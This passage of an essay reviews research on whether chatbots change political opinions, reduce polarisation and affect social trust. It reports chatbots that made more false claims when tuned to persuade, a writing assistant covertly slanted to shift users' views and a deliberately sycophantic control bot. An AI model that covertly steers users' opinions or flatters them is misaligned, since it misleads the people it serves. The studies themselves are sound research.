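The evidence that chatbots can change people's minds is much better. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their reasons. A chatbot then argued against those reasons over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and so evidence would not change them.

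In a follow-up, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a person. This counts somewhat against Williams's suggestion that people yield to chatbots because a machine doesn't threaten their status. But the supposed person was still a chatbot, and few human opponents are as patient and well informed.

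The largest study of political persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in Britain and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

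The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points, so someone at 40 would typically move to about 49. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point, though a vote is harder to change than a rating.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested what made a model more persuasive:

| What changed | Change in effect, in points |
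|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | +1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.50 |
| Choosing, at each turn, the reply that a second model rated most persuasive (open models) | +2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, in place of a general instruction to persuade | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.43 |

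The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed mainly in post-training, the stage in which developers shape how an already trained model replies. What a company does at that stage can therefore matter more than a tenfold increase in computing power. Tailoring the model's case to someone's age, party and opinions made little difference, since most people seem to respond to much the same arguments.

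Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, mattered a great deal. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Simply telling the model to be persuasive worked better than two techniques that human campaigners use, deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic conversation about personal experience) and moral reframing (an appeal to the listener's own values).

This supports only part of Williams's third premise. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 9, so roughly two-thirds of the effect needed no patience or dialogue. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger British study is more convincing on conversation, though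 the two studies nearly agree on tailoring.

### Elections in three countries

People might be less willing to change their minds about a favourite candidate than about bus fares. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues therefore had chatbots argue for particular candidates before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025).

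In the United States, conversations with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved candidate preferences by about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. Perhaps Americans had already heard so much about Trump and Harris that the chatbots could tell them little new. In a separate experiment, a chatbot that supported a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved the proposal's strongest opponents by almost 15 points.

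When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the chatbots' effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Removing personalisation did not detectably reduce the effect.

About a third of the American effect, or one point out of 100, remained roughly 41 days later. In the British study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect, or three to four points, remained after a month. Both effects came from single conversations, and people who hear the same facts repeatedly might retain more.

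A small average shift can also hide very different changes. In the file *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee of an earlier version of the American study pointed out that a voter who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded almost nothing, and suggested counting how many people crossed the midpoint. Another referee thought readers might find the results mildly reassuring, because the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate compared with cable news or opinionated relatives.

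All these participants had agreed to the conversation. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In a real campaign, they would also hear from the other side.

### Who chooses the direction

These experiments show that chatbots can move opinions, but the researchers chose the direction. The pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots each moved people towards the candidate they supported. The convergence argument also depends on most chatbots pushing people towards the same accurate and moderate views.

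The spread of opinion can narrow because everyone moves towards one chosen position, as in a successful propaganda campaign, so a narrower spread is not enough to show that AI has drawn opinions together. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining the most persuasive methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. If half of a population disagreed at the start, the other half would have to move by only about 5.7 points to produce that average. The gap between the two halves would then shrink by around 20 points because everyone had moved towards the position that the model's operator picked.

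If each half instead uses a chatbot that argues for its own side, and each again moves about 5.7 points but in opposite directions, the gap widens by about 11 points. Chatbots could therefore unite or divide people, depending on who runs them and who chooses to use them.

Factual claims persuade people best, but participants apparently responded to them whether or not they were true. In the British study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

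The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was neither more persuasive nor detectably less so. Lin and colleagues likewise found that the accuracy of a chatbot's statements did not predict how persuasive they were. If people can't tell true claims from false ones, opinions will converge on the truth only when developers make their chatbots truthful.

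Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The pattern held in all three countries and for all 12 models they checked, even though the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. A conservative who notices several errors in the case for their own candidate might reasonably conclude that the chatbot is careless with their side.

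In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried over three exchanges to move people from economic misconceptions to the view that most academic economists hold. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. If politicians and broadcasters convince half the country that a chatbot is partisan, it can lose influence over that half without changing any of its answers.

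### Chatbots compared with a web search

The experiments on persuasion used chatbots that argued for a position. Luettgau and colleagues studied the more ordinary situation of someone wanting to learn about a political issue. In randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, some participants researched political subjects with a chatbot and others searched the web. Afterwards, both groups believed more true statements and fewer false ones, and they improved by about the same amount.

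Many people already use chatbots to look up political information. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers took part in the study, reports a survey of 2,499 adults around the time of Britain's 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used one for this purpose.

The result is good news about accuracy, but it supports the convergence argument less than it may appear to. If a chatbot informs people about as well as a search engine, someone who switches from search to a chatbot ends up no better informed. Any gain would have to come from people who used to rely on social media or who would otherwise not have looked anything up, and the trials did not compare chatbots with either alternative.

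Chatbots might also reach people who would never have looked up a claim. A user can ask about a rumour during a conversation about dinner, or tag Grok under a post without leaving X. But the person who asks for a fact-check is often trying to win an argument, and the other person may not accept the answer.

### Influence without instructions to persuade

AI systems can also shift opinions when the user wants help with something else. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set it to favour one side without telling them. People who wrote with it argued for that side more often and leaned further towards it in a survey afterwards.

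An AI-written summary could have a similar effect through what it includes, as the slanted search results did in the experiment on ranked-choice voting. If millions of people see the same slightly slanted summary above their search results, it could bring their opinions together without anyone arguing for anything. This would be hard to notice because few people would have read anything different.

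The researchers chose the slant in both experiments, so the results show that AI can influence people without their noticing, but not that ordinary products have moved the public in any particular direction.

AI can also moderate opinions without supplying information. *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments with 5,000 participants on a website built for research on public deliberation. In one, an AI system asked people to state the arguments for their own position on gun rules related to mental health. People with extreme positions became more moderate than those who only wrote down their reflections or had an AI correct their grammar. Perhaps they found they had fewer arguments than they thought. Unlike the moderation Williams and Matthews describe, this kind doesn't depend on everyone hearing the same facts.

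No published trial seems to have run the most direct test of convergence, which would give some people an ordinary chatbot for several months, keep others from using one, and measure the political attitudes of both groups. The closest is the eight-week field experiment on universal basic income, which found little effect on political views but used a chatbot secretly set up to persuade people.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the true effect is one point on a scale from 0 to 100, which is about how much of the American election effect remained after 41 days. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Measuring everyone's opinions beforehand would reduce that number considerably, but a trial with a few hundred participants would still be far too small.

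Some political scientists expect the effect to be small. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform them, and that most people will go on consuming little political news. David Rand, a senior author of both large persuasion studies, is less sceptical. According to Scientific American, he says the findings go against the usual belief that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics. The two views are compatible if a nine-minute political conversation with a chatbot can change people's opinions but such conversations are rare.

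### Moderate answers can be wrong

Burn-Murdoch describes the chatbots as pushing people towards "more moderate and expert-aligned stances", but moderate and expert-aligned stances can differ. Experts agree that vaccines don't cause autism, which is one camp's position and not a midpoint between the two. Experts can also estimate what a tax would do to incomes and investment, but they can't settle how high taxes should be, because that depends partly on how much inequality is acceptable.

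Chatbots may also treat a policy as reasonable just because it exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports a test in which six chatbots chose between policies with the same advantages and drawbacks. They supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as already in force, and about 34% of the time when it was presented as new. An existing policy can be worth keeping, because change is disruptive and people have made plans around the old rules. But if chatbots doubt every reform by default, people who follow their advice will agree more with one another and become harder to convince that something needs fixing.

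The history of television shows a risk of drawing opinions together. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who challenged racial segregation on buses in the American South. Network news gave Americans a shared picture of the world, but it largely excluded people who turned out to be right. A few years later, Smith could say the same things on air without trouble, so the consensus did change, but the networks didn't lead that change.

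People who rely on the same source also share its mistakes. Suppose a hundred people each rely on a different source, and each source is wrong about 20% of questions, independently of the others. On almost any question, about 80 of them will be right and can correct the rest. If all hundred switch to one chatbot that is wrong about only 5% of questions, each of them will be better informed, but on one question in twenty they will all be wrong, with nobody to point it out. This example exaggerates the contrast, because real sources are less independent and real chatbots differ more. It still shows how people can become more accurate on average while their views become less varied.

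Williams accepts that expert opinion is sometimes wrong and that a loss of variety could be dangerous. Mihm similarly warns in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (2026) that a consensus produced by AI could be a new kind of groupthink. The danger would be greatest where a government could order every major chatbot to repeat the official version of events.

The sources chatbots rely on could also get worse. Vox points out that chatbots take readers and revenue from the news organisations whose reporting they summarise, and that Wikipedia's volunteer editors fear a flood of poor AI-written edits. If fewer reporters attend a town's council meetings, every chatbot may give the same thin account of them. Roper observes that a few technology companies now hold some of the power that newspaper owners used to have.

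### Agreement without goodwill

People who come to agree on an issue may not like or trust each other more. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) reports two preregistered trials with representative samples of Americans in which conversations with an AI chatbot reduced polarisation. Participants who talked to the chatbot also came to see people on the other side as morally more similar to themselves, while participants given the other treatments did not.

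Walter then gave participants a chance to act on this in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who has no say. The conversations had no significant effect on how much participants sent to someone with a different opinion. The game measures generosity rather than trust, since the sender doesn't depend on the other person's actions. Still, the result suggests that people may change what they say about their opponents without changing how they treat them.

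Other critics doubt that consensus is the right aim. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object to theories of democracy in which "cool reasoning replaces the jostle of politics". In these theories, well-informed individuals either put their interests aside and reason their way to the common good, or make separate judgements that add up to a wise decision. Farrell and Han argue that politics is also about power, and about groups who organise to get what they need.

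A landlord and a tenant might both accept a chatbot's summary of the research on rent control, which says that a cap would keep rents down for people who already have a flat but discourage builders from putting up new ones. Even with the same understanding of the research, the tenant would still want the cap and the landlord would still oppose it, because their interests differ. If a chatbot persuaded the tenant to take a more moderate view, it might simply have helped the landlord.

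Williams could reply that the two are better off arguing about who should bear the cost than about whether the research is a hoax. That seems right, and it is probably the best argument for convergence on facts. But it gives no reason to welcome convergence on policy. Burn-Murdoch counted any step away from the extremes as moderation, so the test did not distinguish convergence on facts from convergence on policy.

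## Whether AI makes people readier to hear opponents

The landlord and the tenant may never agree about rent control, but they can still be more or less willing to hear each other out. According to the affirmation argument, chatbots will make people less willing. Several research teams have tried to make people more willing by having them talk to a chatbot that plays a political opponent or argues against them.

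### Why people avoid their opponents

Many people would rather not hear the other side, and Frimer, Skitka and Motyl found that some give up money to avoid it. M. Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla used location data from millions of American smartphones and found that Thanksgiving dinners shared across party lines ended earlier than those within one party. People seem to avoid opposing views partly because they overestimate how unpleasant hearing them will be, a bias that Charles Dorison, Julia Minson and Todd Rogers found in 2019.

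People also misjudge what their opponents believe, often imagining them as more extreme than they are. Someone who thinks Republicans don't care about the environment at all has little reason to ask a Republican about it.

Meeting real opponents might correct both mistakes, but it is hard to arrange because the people who most need it are the least likely to turn up. It also doesn't always work. In a study published in 2022, Erik Santoro and David Broockman had strangers from opposing parties talk to each other. They reported that people who described their perfect day came to dislike the other party less, while those who discussed their political disagreements did not. Attempts to show people opposing views on Twitter have also had disappointing results.

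### The price of avoiding a conversation

Benjamin Lira Luttges, Noah Castelo and two colleagues tested what they call synthetic contact, a conversation with a chatbot that represents the other political side. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports five preregistered studies with 3,960 Americans who identified with one of the two main parties.

In the first study, 608 people chose repeatedly between talking about immigration with an opponent for three minutes and writing about their own death for some number of minutes. The opponent was a live person for half of them and an AI for the other half. The researchers varied the writing time until each participant had no preference between the two options. Participants then had to carry out the last option they had picked. On average, they considered three minutes with a human opponent as bad as 9.65 minutes of writing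 about their death, compared with 5.06 minutes for an AI opponent.

Those averages exaggerate the difference for a typical participant, since the medians were 3.38 minutes for a human opponent and 3.00 for an AI. The gap in the averages comes mainly from a minority who were especially reluctant to face a person. They may be the people most worth reaching, but the study doesn't show that a chatbot halves most people's reluctance.

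Some participants talked to a real opponent, and those conversations were civil, with no insults or swearing. In one, a Democrat and a Republican agreed that immigration was good but should be legal, and each admitted to disagreeing with their own party. However, those who dreaded the meeting most would have chosen the death exercise, so these conversations were between the more willing participants.

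### Learning from an inaccurate bot

In the second study, 500 people rated their agreement with six statements about being a green consumer, on a scale from 1 to 5, and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. They then spent ten minutes asking a chatbot how that party thinks about environmental policy. The chatbot used GPT-4o with a short instruction to answer as a member of that party. The researchers also gave the chatbots the same six statements.

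| Party | Members' own answers | Opponents' guess | Bot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Democrats thought that the average Republican rejected green consumption, when the average Republican moderately supported it. Both bots gave more extreme answers than real members of their parties. But the Republican bot's answers were much closer to real Republicans' views than the Democrats' guesses were, so Democrats who moved their guesses towards the bot's answers became more accurate.

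This reasoning works less well for Republicans, whose average guess about Democrats was already closer to the truth than the Democratic bot was. Their individual guesses still improved a little, probably because some had started far too high or too low. Democrats who learned more also tended to warm more to Republicans, but there was no such link among Republicans. Someone who already understands the other side has little to learn from such a bot and might pick up a caricature from it.

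Participants' ratings of the other party rose by 4.3 points on the feeling thermometer, from 29.3 to 33.7. That study had no control group, but the third study had two. Its 679 participants, all Democrats, spent ten minutes talking to a Republican bot, debating with a bot whether cats or dogs are better, or playing the arcade game Space Invaders. Afterwards, those who had talked to the Republican bot rated Republicans at 29.2, while both control groups rated them at about 17 (d = 0.58 to 0.59). So the warming came from the political conversation rather than from chatting to a friendly machine. A language model used to rate the transcripts scored the cats-and-dogs bot as slightly more empathetic than the Republican one.

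### Choosing a real conversation

The fourth study is the most direct test of willingness to engage because it recorded what people chose to do. Its 1,069 participants talked for five minutes with either an opposing bot about immigration or the cats-and-dogs bot. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about death for three minutes. Of those who had talked to the opposing bot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had talked to the cats-and-dogs bot. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an increase of about 1 to 12 percentage points.

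The 61% doesn't mean that most Americans are keen to talk to their opponents. The alternative was deliberately unpleasant, and someone who prefers three minutes on immigration policy to three minutes contemplating death might still avoid the subject in everyday conversation. Participants also made the choice straight after the chat.

The fifth study tested how long the warmth lasts, and by all three of the researchers' estimates, most of it faded. Among 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with a Republican bot raised ratings of Republicans by 9.75 points compared with the control group (d = 0.46). A week later the difference was 1.03 points (d = 0.05), which could easily be due to chance. In a second analysis, better suited to data with many ratings near zero, about a fifth of the effect remained. In a third, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers added the third study's follow-up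 and got a d of 0.12, with most of the lasting effect among the more extreme partisans.

The effects of conversations between people can fade too. In Santoro and Broockman's study, they had disappeared within three months. But Lira Luttges and colleagues didn't offer participants a real conversation again after a week, so nobody knows whether the rise from 61% to 67% lasted.

The bots in the last two studies were also unusually pleasant opponents. Their instructions were to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, admit where their own party gets things wrong, bring up shared values, and be warm and self-deprecating. A participant who chose a conversation with a person because the bot was so pleasant might have been disappointed.

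### A bot that doesn't fit its party

A human opponent's party and opinions usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one people react to. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to pick the issue that mattered most to them and write their position on it. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 then presented itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with that position. The conversation lasted up to four exchanges.

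The table compares three of the chatbots with the fourth, which shared both the participant's party and opinion. The gap in warmth is the difference between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth (points out of 100) | Satisfaction (five-point scale) | Trust in AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.45 |
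| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

An opponent who agreed reduced the gap most, mainly because participants warmed to the other party by 4.3 points. They also came to see the two parties as much closer on the issue they had discussed. The dissenter from their own party narrowed the gap by making them feel 2.3 points colder towards their own side. That counts as lower affective polarisation, but it hardly suggests that participants became readier to hear opponents.

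The last row matters most here because only that chatbot took the opposing side and disagreed with participants. It raised warmth towards the other party by 2.3 points, but its effect on polarisation disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. This is less encouraging than the results on synthetic contact. The difference may be because participants in those studies asked the bot what the other side thinks, whereas this bot contradicted them on the issue they cared about most.

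At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again, and the differences in warmth had disappeared. The only clear effect left was that people who had talked to a dissenter from their own party still saw themselves as further from that party on the issue.

Trust in AI fell most with the two chatbots that defied expectations, which Kim and colleagues see as an obstacle to using such bots outside the laboratory. The distrust may be reasonable, because a "Republican" chatbot that sounds like a Democrat could well strike people as a poor imitation. Participants did rate these bots as less representative of their parties.

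The study also reports that people were less willing to discuss politics in future after all three of these conversations than the comparison group was. But the question was about talking to the group that the chatbot represented, so people who had met an opposing-party bot answered about their opponents, while the comparison group answered about its own party. Most people prefer talking to their own side whichever bot they have just met. Comparing the two opposing-party bots with each other is fairer, and willingness to talk to the other party was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale after the bot that disagreed than after the other. Because every participant talked to a bot, the experiment can't establish whether either conversation made people more or less willing than before.

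### From warmer feelings to tolerance

Few of these experiments measure political tolerance. Zhu and colleagues measured it and found that arguing with a chatbot increased tolerance no more than writing an essay did. Some participants defended their own opinion, and others argued for the other side. Political intolerance fell slightly in both groups during the first session but had returned to its original level two weeks later.

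The measure may have missed some improvement, because 40% of participants began with the lowest possible intolerance score. The same problem affects the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which found no change in support for partisan violence or undemocratic tactics among people who mostly rejected both at the start.

Zhu and colleagues also asked participants how well they had understood the other side's perspective during the task. People who defended their own opinion against a chatbot scored much higher than those who defended it in an essay (d = 0.74). Devil's advocates, who argued against their own opinion, scored lower with a chatbot than with an essay (d = 0.53). The researchers suggest that devil's advocates stopped reconsidering their real opinion when a knowledgeable chatbot argued eloquently for it. If so, hearing one's own side argued well can make it harder to understand the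 other, even without flattery.

People who argued for their own opinion on one issue softened that opinion, but not their opinions on three other issues in the survey.

Walter's experiments used nonpartisan chatbots to try to move people towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale, whichever side they started on. In the first experiment, 811 Americans talked for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. Those who talked to the depolarising bot ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group. A significant effect remained a month later, so it lasted longer than the changes in warmth. They also said they better understood people with very different opinions, but they didn't like those people more than before.

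The control group's bot had instructions to validate participants and strengthen their confidence in their opinions, so the experiment in effect compared a moderating chatbot with a sycophantic one. The sycophantic bot doesn't seem to have inflated the result by pushing people apart, because the distance between liberals and conservatives stayed the same in the control group, while it shrank by 15% in the other group. But participants enjoyed and trusted the moderating bot less.

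Walter then compared a depolarising bot with a live person who held the opposite view on immigration and with a written list of arguments. All three had about the same effect on opinions. After talking to a person or reading the list, participants felt they understood their opponents less well than before, while the bot made no significant difference. They enjoyed talking to the bot more than talking to the person. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human partners could earn a dollar by changing the participant's mind and were told not to reveal this.

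### AI as a go-between

AI can also help opponents talk to each other instead of taking the place of one of them. In an early example, Lisa Argyle and colleagues added an assistant to online political chats between people, and Nautilus reports that it made the conversations more civil.

The best-known system for groups is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024. Each group member writes an opinion. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the resulting statement, and the system revises it.

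The original research involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would justify (*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, 2026). Critics such as Volpe object that aiming for a statement everyone can accept may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely with one another. Participants could endorse a joint statement without having to answer an opponent.

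AI facilitation may also discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people, particularly those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying to everyone takes more time than most people have. This would let many more people take part, but those who sent a representative would not have to listen to anyone themselves.

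### Practice or substitute?

Talking to an artificial opponent might be practice for talking to a real one. Braver Angels, an American citizens' movement that tries to reduce political hostility, is testing a tool based on this idea. Its members can rehearse difficult conversations and make mistakes with AI personas, and Braver Angels expects the feedback to help them in later discussions with friends, family and colleagues. If practice works, people who talk to such bots should then have more and better conversations with human opponents.

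But a chatbot doesn't interrupt, sulk or bring the argument up again later. People who get used to this might talk to a chatbot instead of a person, and find human opponents harder to tolerate.

In the fourth study of synthetic contact, willingness to meet a person rose from 61% to 67% after people talked to a bot, which supports the idea that these conversations serve as practice. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) provides further evidence from two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Most of the chatbots argued against one of the participant's extreme political views. Some were firm and direct, while others made the same kind of case but acknowledged the participant's view, hedged their own claims and asked questions. Participants who talked to the second kind were more willing afterwards to talk to people who disagreed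 with them, and to talk to the AI again. They also felt warmer towards human opponents and were more ready to admit the limits of their own knowledge.

The results do not fit the idea that bots were displacing people. If they were, willingness would be expected to rise for the AI and stay flat or fall for humans. But the comparison was with the blunt bot, which may have caused some of the difference by putting people off.

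Politeness seems to matter in other settings too. Storyboard18's *AI boosts online political discourse quality, study finds, but caveats remain* describes an experiment in Britain and the United States in which polite, evidence-based AI replies to people's political posts made those people more open to other views but did not change their own beliefs. This is a problem for the idea that arguing with chatbots is good practice for arguing with people, because human opponents are often neither polite nor well informed, and someone who has argued only with a polite chatbot has had little preparation for them.

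The evidence that people will replace human opponents with chatbots is more indirect. On average, people dread a human opponent more than an artificial one, and in Walter's experiment they enjoyed the artificial one more. That gives reason to expect people to turn to chatbots instead, but neither study let them choose. Ibrahim and colleagues found slightly lower social satisfaction among users of a sycophantic chatbot, which suggests how human company could come to seem less satisfying by comparison, but the effect may not apply to a chatbot that argues back.

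The evidence so far favors practice over substitution, but only for the first few minutes after a conversation. Substitution would be a habit, which a single chat can't create. A good test would give people a chatbot that disagrees with them for several weeks, then let them choose between a human opponent and an artificial one. It would also have them talk with human opponents and compare how those conversations went with similar conversations among people who had never used the bot. None of the experiments described here did this.

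### Ordinary assistants don't play the opponent

All these bots had instructions to represent a party, argue against the user or steer them towards the middle. An ordinary assistant asked about immigration does none of this unless the user requests it. Users could easily do so, since the bots in the first studies of synthetic contact ran on a commercial model with a few sentences of instructions. But the researchers recruited and paid their participants, and Kim and colleagues doubt that committed partisans would seek out such conversations themselves. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, and an assistant that adapts to its user's politics resembles that chatbot more than any of the others.

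An ordinary assistant can still expose people to opposing arguments when they ask for them. Walsh (2025) suggests in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that people who would ignore an argument from a person may find it more credible from an AI. Leah might ask a chatbot why anyone would want to restrict abortion and read the whole answer, even though she would have interrupted Ruth for saying the same thing. She would then know the argument better, but she would have had no practice at hearing it from Ruth.

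## Trust in other people

Most of the people Leah relies on in a year are strangers rather than friends or political opponents. She has to decide whether to trust them, as with the man who sells her a second-hand bicycle, while knowing almost nothing about them. According to the affirmation argument, people will become less willing to trust strangers. Whether chatbots could have that effect depends partly on where such trust comes from, which social scientists were debating long before chatbots existed.

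### Where generalised trust comes from

The political scientist Eric Uslaner argues that people learn generalised trust from their parents and mostly keep it for life. On this view, a trusting woman whose purse is stolen blames the thief and goes on trusting other people. Twin studies have produced very different estimates of how much of this disposition is genetic. In 2010, Patrick Sturgis and colleagues attributed most of the variation in trust among Australian twins to genes, but in 2014 Paul van Lange and colleagues found almost no genetic influence in Dutch families.

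Other researchers think that adults keep revising their trust as they learn how people treat them. Peter Thisted Dinesen found that migrants from low-trust countries who had settled in northern Europe were more trusting than people who had stayed behind. Trusting people may be more likely to emigrate, but that can't explain James Laurence's finding that British workers who lost their jobs were still less trusting years later.

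The fairness of institutions probably matters too. Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle argue that people judge strangers partly by the officials they deal with. Someone who has to bribe a clerk suspects that everyone ahead of them in the queue has paid too. People in more equal countries are also more trusting on average, but those countries tend to have honest officials as well, so it is hard to say how much equality itself contributes. Ethnic diversity seems to matter less than public debate suggests. Dinesen, Merlin Schaeffer and Kim Mannemar Sønderskov reviewed 87 studies in 2020 and found that people in more diverse areas were only slightly less trusting.

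Chatbots are more likely to affect how much people see of each other than the honesty of clerks or the distribution of income, over which they have little direct influence. The evidence that social contact matters for trust is mixed. Robert Putnam, the political scientist who wrote *Bowling Alone* (2000), argued that people learn to trust by joining clubs and spending time with their neighbours. Erik van Ingen and René Bekkers tested this with surveys that followed the same people over time in several countries. They found that joining an association had little effect on trust, and that trusting people were more likely to join. But Jennifer Glanville and colleagues found in American data that people who started to see more of their friends, relatives and neighbours became somewhat more trusting.

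### How fast trust changes

In the first General Social Survey, in 1972, 46% of American adults said that most people can be trusted. By 2018 the share had fallen to 34%, and Pew found the same share in 2023–24, when far fewer Americans used chatbots than do now. The 12-point fall averaged about a quarter of a point a year, and researchers attribute much of it to the deaths of older, more trusting generations rather than to individuals changing their minds.

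Trust can also rise, and faster than that. In Denmark, the trusting share grew from 47% in 1979 to 79% in 2009, about one point a year. Differences between countries are even larger. In the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, which asks the same question in dozens of countries, more than 60% of Norwegians and Swedes gave the trusting answer, compared with fewer than 10% of Colombians and Brazilians.

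None of these figures can yet show an effect of chatbots. If trust usually changes as one generation replaces another, a harmful effect on children might take decades to appear in national averages, and teenagers would be the most important people to study. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot used for company, and 52% used one at least a few times a month. But the main trials of companion use have recruited adults, the youngest of whom were first-year university students.

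### What studies of chatbot users have measured

Researchers have run at least five randomised trials in which people talked to chatbots for two to four weeks, including the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Two other studies surveyed users repeatedly over about a year. None of the seven studies reported generalised trust (trust in strangers) as an outcome. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, satisfaction with relationships and similar outcomes, so any conclusion about generalised trust has to be inferred from those.

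Adding the standard trust question to one of these trials would help little, because it allows only two answers and would probably miss the small change that is plausible after a month. The 0 to 10 scale would detect small changes better, especially if everyone answered it both before and after the trial.

Many studies with "trust" in their titles concern trust in AI rather than in other people. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 3,500 people in ten countries talk to chatbots, and used a version of the trust game to study how far people trusted the chatbot. They found that making it more humanlike did not reliably increase that trust.

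### Time and confidences that move to AI

A man who spends his evenings talking to a chatbot instead of going to the pub has fewer chances to learn that strangers are mostly decent. His friends also see less of him, even if they never use a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest that such losses could add up and, following Putnam, weaken the social participation that sustains trust.

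Their own evidence concerns an earlier step in that process. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, people who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (0.17 standard deviations less for each standard deviation of intensity), and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

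But the researchers measured time with other people only at the follow-up, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen. The heaviest users may always have spent little time with others. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out, and the heaviest users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on knowing why people left.

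Even if the whole association were causal, the change in trust would probably be small. Suppose, for illustration, that a fall of one standard deviation in time with others lowers trust by 0.1 standard deviations. A rise of one standard deviation in chatbot use would reduce time with others by 0.17 standard deviations, and so lower trust by 0.017 standard deviations. The effect would be larger for people who withdraw almost completely, whom an average describes least accurately.

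*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by Folk and Dunn, has better data on timing. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urged caution because their analysis was exploratory. If both results hold, lonely people seek out chatbots and end up feeling lonelier, but there is no clear evidence that their ties to others weaken.

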